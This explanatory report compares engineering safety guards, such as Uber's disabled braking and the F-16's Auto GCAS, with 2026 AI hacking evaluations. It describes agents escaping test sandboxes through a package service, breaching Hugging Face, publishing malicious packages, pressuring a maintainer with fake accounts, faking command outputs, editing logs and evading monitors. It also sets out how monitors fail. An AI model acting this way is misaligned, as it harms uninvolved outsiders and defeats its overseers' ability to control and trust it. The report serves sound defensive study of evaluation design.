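These simulations may be somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general result. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

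These tests are good evidence of the protection Uber lost by disabling Volvo's automatic braking, but none of them measured how often it would have braked needlessly during thousands of ordinary trips.

### The disabled brake was one cause among several

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

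The investigators also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video footage of operators. Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee self-driving tests sufficiently.

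A separate finding was that Uber removed a layer of redundancy and made testing on public roads riskier when it deactivated Volvo's braking system without replacing its "full capabilities". Uber removed another layer about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events during a drive, and using one operator let the company run more cars.

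Each of these decisions had a practical reason, but together they made safety depend almost entirely on one person's attention. The NTSB describes humans as very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so the danger was foreseeable even though a collision was rare.

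### How Uber made both systems run

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

Both technical objections turned out to be solvable. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and its engineers worked with Volvo's on rules that determine, based on the circumstances, which system has priority when both command emergency braking.

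Uber also shortened the one-second delay while it tested the effects, then removed it. The car could now brake hard even when braking would only make a crash less severe, and it could increase its braking four times as fast. At that rate, the car in Tempe could have slowed by at least 16 mph in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The revised software also kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a car running the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

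The company put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can wait longer before it brakes, and a needless stop is less dangerous. Removing the delay might have caused more false alarms at the speeds Uber had used in Tempe.

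### Auto GCAS: a guard that puts the pilot first

The US Air Force uses a guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from human pilots to stop them from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). The pilot can override it.

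FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the system, lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last for two reasons. A mistaken manoeuvre can itself cause a crash, so the system turns itself off if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors. Pilots also switch off a system that keeps interfering. A guard that could prevent 98% of crashes prevents only 49% if pilots have it switched off half the time, so one that could prevent only 80% but never bothers pilots would save more lives.

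False interventions are harder to avoid in fighter aircraft because pilots dive towards the ground on purpose when they attack targets there. A guard that intervened in every steep dive would be useless to them. A test engineer quoted by Airforce Technology said the designers wanted Auto GCAS not to interfere with such attacks or with low-level flight.

### How late is late enough?

Auto GCAS avoids most false interventions by waiting until almost the last moment when its manoeuvre can still work. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a late intervention is less likely to be a mistake.

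This works only if the guard can act forcefully. For an aircraft diving at speed v and angle θ, the height it loses while pulling out at n times the force of gravity is roughly

h = v²(1 − cos θ) / (g(n − 1))

At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up needs about 140 metres of height and a 2 g pull-up about 550. The aircraft descends 100 metres every second, so a 5 g system can wait until about 1.4 seconds before impact. A 2 g system has to act about 5.5 seconds before impact, when the pilot may still be planning to pull up. These figures exclude the time needed to roll level and any safety margin.

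Civilian autopilots generally command less than 2 g, but *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) still reports few needless activations in 61 hours of test flights with a version for small aircraft. LeClair and colleagues suggest that a choice of escape routes reduces the need for a hard pull-up. A slow aircraft can turn quickly, so it may be able to climb to the left or right when it is too late to climb straight ahead.

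Uber's system began its one-second delay after it had detected an emergency, when it could no longer prevent the collision within its own braking limits. It then relied on the operator. Auto GCAS, by contrast, waits only while its manoeuvre can still succeed. LeClair and colleagues write that such a system must not require human intervention, because the pilot may be incapacitated.

### The record of saves

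Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since the system entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives slightly lower figures, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to help complete the recovery. The software also saved an F-22 pilot in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

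The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 went more than eight years without a crash of this kind after the system's installation. Fabara (2012) counts 34 such F-16 accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year. Popular Science reports that roughly two-thirds of F-16s have the system. At the earlier accident rate, that share of the fleet would have had about 14 such accidents in eight years, close to the number of saves. The comparison is rough because fleet size and the amount of flying have changed, but it suggests that most of the saves prevented real crashes.

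The number of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly. LeClair and colleagues write that military versions must rarely activate needlessly, but that some needless activations are to be expected because of combat missions and the limits of the technology.

### When the guard causes the accident

For civilian aircraft, LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false intervention. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts too early or unnecessarily. In an erroneous activation, a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map, makes the system take control and possibly steer a safe aircraft into danger. They propose a goal of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in normal cruise. For erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, the proposed limit is one per 100,000 hours in cruise and one per 10,000 near airports.

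They judge the overall effect by a risk ratio, which is the risk of a collision when the guard is active divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without a guard. With one, it has 10: three that the guard was never designed to prevent, five that it tries and fails to prevent, and two that it causes. The ratio is 10/100 = 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk.

Even so, the two crashes the guard causes deserve more weight than the five it fails to prevent, because those two flights would have been safe without it. LeClair and colleagues draw this lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a system meant to make the aircraft safer contributed to fatal crashes. They conclude that a guard's makers must look for the collisions it could cause as well as show how many it prevents.

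### Late intervention with a learned controller

Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, so its record can't show how a guard affects training. But a late guard should interfere less with a learned policy, because it changes fewer of the policy's actions. It should also reduce masking. If the guard waits until the warehouse robot has almost no other way to avoid a worker, a trigger is much stronger evidence that the policy has failed.

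However, a guard that acts late has to be more complicated. Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation, a terrain map and a prediction of how the aircraft will move, and an error in any of these can make it act wrongly or too late. A guard for the warehouse robot could adjust the stopping range to the robot's speed, which would add only one measurement to the rule. At 1 metre per second, a one-metre range would still leave a wide margin for a worker walking towards the robot, and the robot would stop for far fewer people who are just passing by.

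## The 2026 cyber evaluations run without safeguards

When Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, it relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each ran hacking tests with misuse classifiers off to measure what the models themselves could do, and similarly relied on other protections for outsiders. Models in all three sets of tests attacked real people or organisations unrelated to the tests.

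| Organisation | Guards off | Guards on | What failed | What exposed the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misuse classifiers and the review of risky commands | Isolated test machines, limits on internet traffic, security monitoring | A package service gave agents a way out, and staff let a run continue after an alert | An alert on unusual identity-related calls |
| Anthropic | Misuse classifiers and misuse monitoring | Separation from the company's own systems | A misconfiguration left the test network open | A search of old transcripts |
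| AISI | Misuse classifiers and limits on internet access | Separation from its other systems, general security monitoring | No guard stood between the agents and the public | An alert on Tor traffic |

### OpenAI's unheeded alert

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a service inside its research network. Many training and test runs used the same login for this service.

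Agents found that they could leave messages for one another on this service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

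The agents continued until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. After another alert the following day, OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test tasks ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't notice. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

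On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to the systems that control identities and permissions. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

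OpenAI's tripwire had therefore worked 14 days before the first Hugging Face server was compromised. Port sweeps are common in hacking exercises, so such an alert is easy to dismiss, but the responders already knew that this activity had spread beyond the task. Stopping the run might only have delayed the agents, who needed just a day to get past the repairs in July. Keeping it stopped until someone understood the message board would have had a better chance of working. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the board's significance by early July, and agents later used a rebuilt version to share stolen login details.

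The leaks also affected what the research model learned. It had trained while the message board and unintended internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by probing systems outside their task. A policy can learn to keep testing a barrier that occasionally fails during training, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs.

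Impossible tasks added to the problem. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

### Anthropic finds its incidents in old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. No alarm had gone off at Anthropic or its testing partner, and the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

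The test network was supposed to be isolated to protect outsiders, but the misconfiguration had left it open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and got into the real company's database. An unreleased research model broke into someone else's system after its assigned target reached a 24-hour time limit and shut down. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

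PyPI's security systems limited the damage by removing the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of them still leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a group of transcripts with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident happened in January, so attacks on real systems had gone unnoticed for about half a year.

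A more basic control, the command for ending the task, failed in the January run because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to quit after it accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic later tested how much a working exit could help. It replayed the research model's run from the point where the target disappeared, adding a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns. Evaluators could add such an exit to any test, but a model that gives up too easily will score below its real ability.

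### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had no barrier to break through. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it catalogued 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

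That is about one Mythos 5 run in five, compared with one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review. The two rates measure different things, because Anthropic's covers many models and many tests. AISI's challenge was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

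AISI had left some guards on. Virtual machines kept the agents separate from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But none of these guards was meant to protect the public. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It used Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. The Tor traffic set off AISI's general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

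People with no connection to the test prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

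### Would production safeguards have caught the attacks?

OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards in their public products would have caught these attacks. The claim is strongest for misuse classifiers. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through the classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while it was still processing the instructions, probably because these describe a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session. OpenAI says its filters would also have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work.

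The classifiers would have prevented the attacks by blocking the tests, because they block hacking whether the target is a practice machine or a stranger's computer. That suits a public product, but for a tester, any block before the model leaves the practice network is a false intervention.

The claim doesn't cover the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5 either, since, as iTnews points out, it comes without Fable 5's classifiers.

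After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It found that changing the harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) and the system prompt (the standing instructions for a session), rather than adding a filter, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness and prompt in one place and to those of Codex, its programming tool, in another, and describes the experiments as preliminary. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, whereas the tests had used a shorter, generic one.

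The new harness and prompt led the model to make fewer attempts, whereas a filter blocks some of the attempts a model makes. A similar change could be an easy way to improve a hacking test, but it works only as long as the model follows its instructions.

Other experiments show how unreliable that can be. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

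*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported AISI's own replays, in which Mythos 5 continued from a summary of earlier work. The researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 4.7 was more responsive. In Anthropic's replays, it targeted the real company's website about 69% of the time, but a notice on the site prohibiting access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

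Review by a second model is a real guard because it can block a command regardless of the first model's output. OpenAI's version, "auto-review", would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. Anthropic used its first three incidents to test Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, which checks transcripts for harmful behaviour after the event.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Offline monitor, without the reasoning |
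|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of attack actions | No figure given |
| Research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Auto mode brings in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If the refusals fell at random, that would take about 7 actions at Mythos 5's refusal rate and 11 at Opus 4.7's, but roughly 270 at the research model's, enough for an agent to do a great deal of damage. Anthropic suspects that auto mode refused so few of the research model's actions because the run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block.

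The models also reacted differently when auto mode blocked an action. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which auto mode also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor, itself a Claude model, to classify the activity as allowed. This was a common-cause failure, because the controller's mistake also caused the guard to fail. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have solved that problem but created another, because the monitor caught the research model only after that model had written that it was harming a real company. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents.

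OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning more widely and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The system might work better on OpenAI's models than Anthropic's monitoring did on Mythos 5, because OpenAI's models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the test's graders. But OpenAI's ordinary monitoring had already produced a warning two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

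All these results benefit from hindsight, because the companies tested their guards on attacks they already knew about. Anthropic also designed its new blocking monitors, which it says catch the behaviour reliably, after finding these incidents. Its simpler claim, that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, is easier to believe. A block on outside traffic doesn't use the model's reasoning as input, so Mythos 5 couldn't have got past one by giving a persuasive justification. But the block has to cover every route, since OpenAI's agents got out through the service that OpenAI had provided for software packages.

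### What the open tests revealed

There is still a good argument for these tests, because with classifiers on, each of Anthropic's sessions would have ended almost immediately, and nobody would have learned how the models behave during 10 to 34 hours of work on a task that is going badly. AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this severe, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the rules.

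Anthropic also changed its view of its model because of the transcripts. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased. Researchers had shown separate copies of the model each result from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way.

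At one point in the replays, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model was no less likely to go ahead. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

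Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in AISI's case. They resumed Mythos 5's run after adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it carried on attacking in every run. A test that only asked the model about its intentions would have given a misleadingly good result.

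Anthropic also found a probable contributing cause in its training. It had left out several tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. It now regards this as a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely and might not have looked for this problem without the transcripts.

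These benefits required turning off the classifiers, but it's much less clear that they required connecting to the real internet. AISI's follow-up tests used AI models to simulate the outside world, so agents received realistic replies but none of their commands reached a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI turned off that model's classifiers to see what the model would attempt without interventions.

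Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
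| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's own simulations produced much higher rates of severe misconduct, at 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. The absolute rates are therefore not very informative, but Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests.

The best remaining argument for a real connection is that simulations are a weaker guide to how a model treats real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

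The improvement in newer Claude models is also hard to interpret. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether their restraint came from better training or from this suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason.

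A live connection would settle some of these doubts but could harm uninvolved people. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Obstacles inside a simulation can also hide a model's willingness to attack. When Opus 5 and the newer Claude models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it often investigated outsiders as possible targets, and it might have gone further if the next step had been easier.

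## How to keep guards active and learn from their triggers

A guard usually ends an episode when testers most want to know what the policy would have done next. They can often find out without removing the guard from the real system, but they need a good record of each trigger and a safe place to continue the episode.

### A live guard with a full record

The simplest design leaves the guard on and adds a recorder. The table lists what the recorder should save each time the guard triggers, using the warehouse robot as an example.

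| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and sensor readings for the last 30 seconds | Restarting the episode in a simulator |
| Proposed action | 3 m/s, straight ahead | Judging the policy |
| Executed action | Full braking | Checking that the guard worked |
| Rule and reading | Two-metre stop, object at 1.96 m | Sorting triggers by cause |
| Versions | Policy 212, guard 4, guard acting | Comparing counts fairly |
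| Outcome | Stopped 16 cm from a worker, trigger justified | Separating real triggers from false ones |

If the recorder saved only the executed action, the record would not show whether the controller or the guard stopped the robot. The outcome needs a second entry, made after a person has reviewed the episode and decided whether the guard was right to act.

The recorder should also run between triggers. Testers can't calculate a trigger rate without knowing how often the robot met people, and any danger the guard missed will appear only in recordings made between triggers. A hundred four-byte readings, taken ten times a second, come to only about 14 megabytes an hour. Video takes far more space, so the recorder might keep it only for the 30 seconds before and after each trigger.

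The recorder must never delay the brakes. A one-way connection from the guard to the recorder prevents a full disk from delaying a stop. During a test, a broken recorder is still a good reason not to start the next episode.

For a language model, the state is the transcript so far plus a copy of the machine it is working on, and the action is a command. This record needs protection from the model itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's July incident. Agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, which put false outputs in over 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. Agents also edited some action logs they could reach,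 but the transcripts came from a separate source, which the investigators never saw them change. A recorder for such agents should therefore run outside the machine they control and save the commands that machine actually ran.

Someone also has to read the records. Before the 2026 incidents were discovered, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Its July search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 50% chance.

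### Log-only mode

In log-only mode the guard records what it would have done but doesn't act, so the episode continues. On a real warehouse floor this is dangerous. If the policy drives at a worker in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 39% chance that it will do so at least once in 500 log-only episodes, with nothing to stop the robot.

The same 500 episodes are harmless in a simulator or on a closed floor with foam dummies. Among real people, log-only mode is acceptable only if another active guard prevents the same harm. Having a person ready to take over is not enough, as the Tempe crash showed.

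The best use of log-only mode on a real floor is to test a new guard while the old one stays on. Suppose engineers want to replace the two-metre stop with a range that depends on the robot's speed. They let the old rule keep controlling the brakes and only log the new rule's decisions. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second passes a worker 1.5 metres away, only the old rule triggers, so that stop may be unnecessary. If a robot is moving at 4 metres per second towards a worker 2.5 metres away, only the new rule triggers, because the old rule will act too late. After a few weeks, the engineers have a list of every disagreement. They should compare the rules only at the moment when either first triggers in each encounter, because after the old rule stops the robot, the new rule's decisions are based on a stationary robot.

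Running a misuse classifier in log-only mode can also make a second test unnecessary, because one set of hacking runs gives both the model's success rate without the guard and the share of successes the classifier would have blocked. If the model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and the classifier flagged 57 of those 60 before the break-in, the success rate with the guard active would have been about 3%. This estimate assumes that a flag ends the session. If the guard blocks only one command, the model may try another route, and the log can't show whether that would have worked.

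A guard left in log-only mode by mistake is worse than no guard, since everyone will believe it is working. Engineers can make the log-only setting expire at the end of each test and display it where operators will see it. A tripwire can also become log-only by accident if people don't act on its alarms, which is close to what happened with OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

### Replaying a triggered episode

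A replay continues a recorded episode in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt:

1. Load the state from a second or two before the trigger.
2. Let the same version of the policy continue, with the guard in log-only mode.
3. Repeat a few hundred times, varying whatever the record doesn't settle, such as where the worker walks next.
4. Count the continuations that end in a collision.

Suppose the robot's guard triggers three times in a week, and engineers replay each trigger 200 times. The robot hits the worker in 180 replays of one trigger, 20 of another and none of the third, so the guard prevented about 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 = 1 accident. Without the replays, the engineers would know only that it had prevented between zero and three. They also learn from the replays which of the three episodes to investigate.

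The estimate of how many accidents the guard prevented depends on how the simulated workers behave. If real workers jump clear more often than simulated ones, the estimate is too high. Engineers can run the replays with careless, average and alert workers and report the range. That range won't account for missing data, such as a wet floor that nobody recorded, because every replay will have the robot steering and braking on a dry one.

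Repetition matters because a single recorded outcome may be luck. Anthropic restarted its research model from different points in the July transcripts. In the original run, the model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, which looked reassuring, but in most of the other continuations it kept attacking.

Replays have a particular weakness with language models, which may notice that their surroundings are simulated. Testers can sometimes avoid this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. Simulating the open internet for a hacking exercise seems harder, since GPT-6 Astra wrote in most of AISI's simulated runs that the results were fabricated. Models have also said this of real settings, as when Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.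 Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model has said it is in a simulation.

### Paired tests

Replays start from triggers, so they can't show how a guard affects ordinary episodes. To measure this, testers run the same policy twice from the same starting points, once with the guard on and once with it off, in a simulator or a sealed environment. During the "off" runs, they can leave the guard in log-only mode to record when it would have acted without affecting the run.

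Suppose the warehouse robot attempts 1,000 simulated deliveries in each condition.

| | Succeeds with guard off | Fails with guard off |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with guard on | 850 | 100 |
| Fails with guard on | 20 | 30 |

The success rate is 95% with the guard and 87% without it. Two separate sets of random deliveries would have given roughly the same percentages, but only the paired test identifies the 20 deliveries that failed because of the guard, perhaps because it stopped the robot for people behind a fence until time ran out. Engineers can examine each one and adjust the rule. The 100 deliveries that succeeded only because of the guard are equally useful as a list of situations the policy can't yet handle.

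Language models make pairing harder because they can respond differently each time. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, two runs will have different outcomes half the time, even if the guard does nothing. Testers need many runs of each task in each condition before they can attribute a difference to the guard.

Testers should also change only one thing between the two conditions. OpenAI changed both the harness and the system prompt in its experiment after the July incident, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the hundredfold drop in attacks on outside infrastructure. Testing all four combinations would separate their effects, which a company would need to know if it wanted to add only one of them to its hacking tests.

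### Which guards a test may relax

A guard spoils a measurement if it acts on the behaviour being measured, but usually does much less harm to the measurement if it only limits the consequences of that behaviour. Before relaxing a guard, testers can ask whether it changes the score and whether anyone outside the test depends on it. For a test of hacking skill, the answers are as follows:

| Guard | Effect on the score | Setting for the test |
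|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Blocks most of the task | Log-only |
| Second model that reviews risky commands | Blocks some permitted attacks | Log-only |
| Network block | None, unless the task needs the internet | On |
| Monitor that stops attacks on anything but the practice targets | None, if it makes few mistakes | On |

The classifier and the review protect outsiders in ordinary use, so before testers relax either one, the network block and the monitor have to provide that protection instead. The NTSB criticised Uber for turning off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing the protection it gave.

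The right setting depends on what testers want to learn. If they want to know whether a model would attack a stranger given the chance, the network block affects the behaviour they are measuring. They still shouldn't open the network, but they can simulate the outside world, as AISI did in its follow-up tests.

A network block can undermine even a test of skill if nobody has checked that the tasks can still be done. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which required Google Drive files that the block made unreachable. The agent worked on it at length and tried to get out through the package service. Four days later, another agent that needed an unreachable file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating the agents' first message board. The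 block was sensible, but OpenAI needed to either supply the files or drop the tasks.

### The new rules for hacking tests

After the incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all changed their procedures to strengthen the guards that limit consequences, but continued testing without classifiers. These changes fit this way of choosing guards.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it also follows itself:

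- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside.
- Testers check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the environment and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This happens offline and ideally inside a second isolated environment.
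- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions.
- A monitor that knows these limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The rules also cover the wording of the prompt. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network block fails. In Anthropic's incidents, the statement that the models had no access was false, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

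OpenAI's plan focuses more on the network. High-risk workloads get one layer of network isolation around each test machine and an independent one around the whole computing cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services so that none can be used to bypass both layers, as the package service was. It is also adding "deception-based tripwires". A common example in computer security is a fake password that no legitimate program would use. Almost nothing harmless can trigger such a tripwire, so it largely avoids the problem that most alarms for rare dangers are false.

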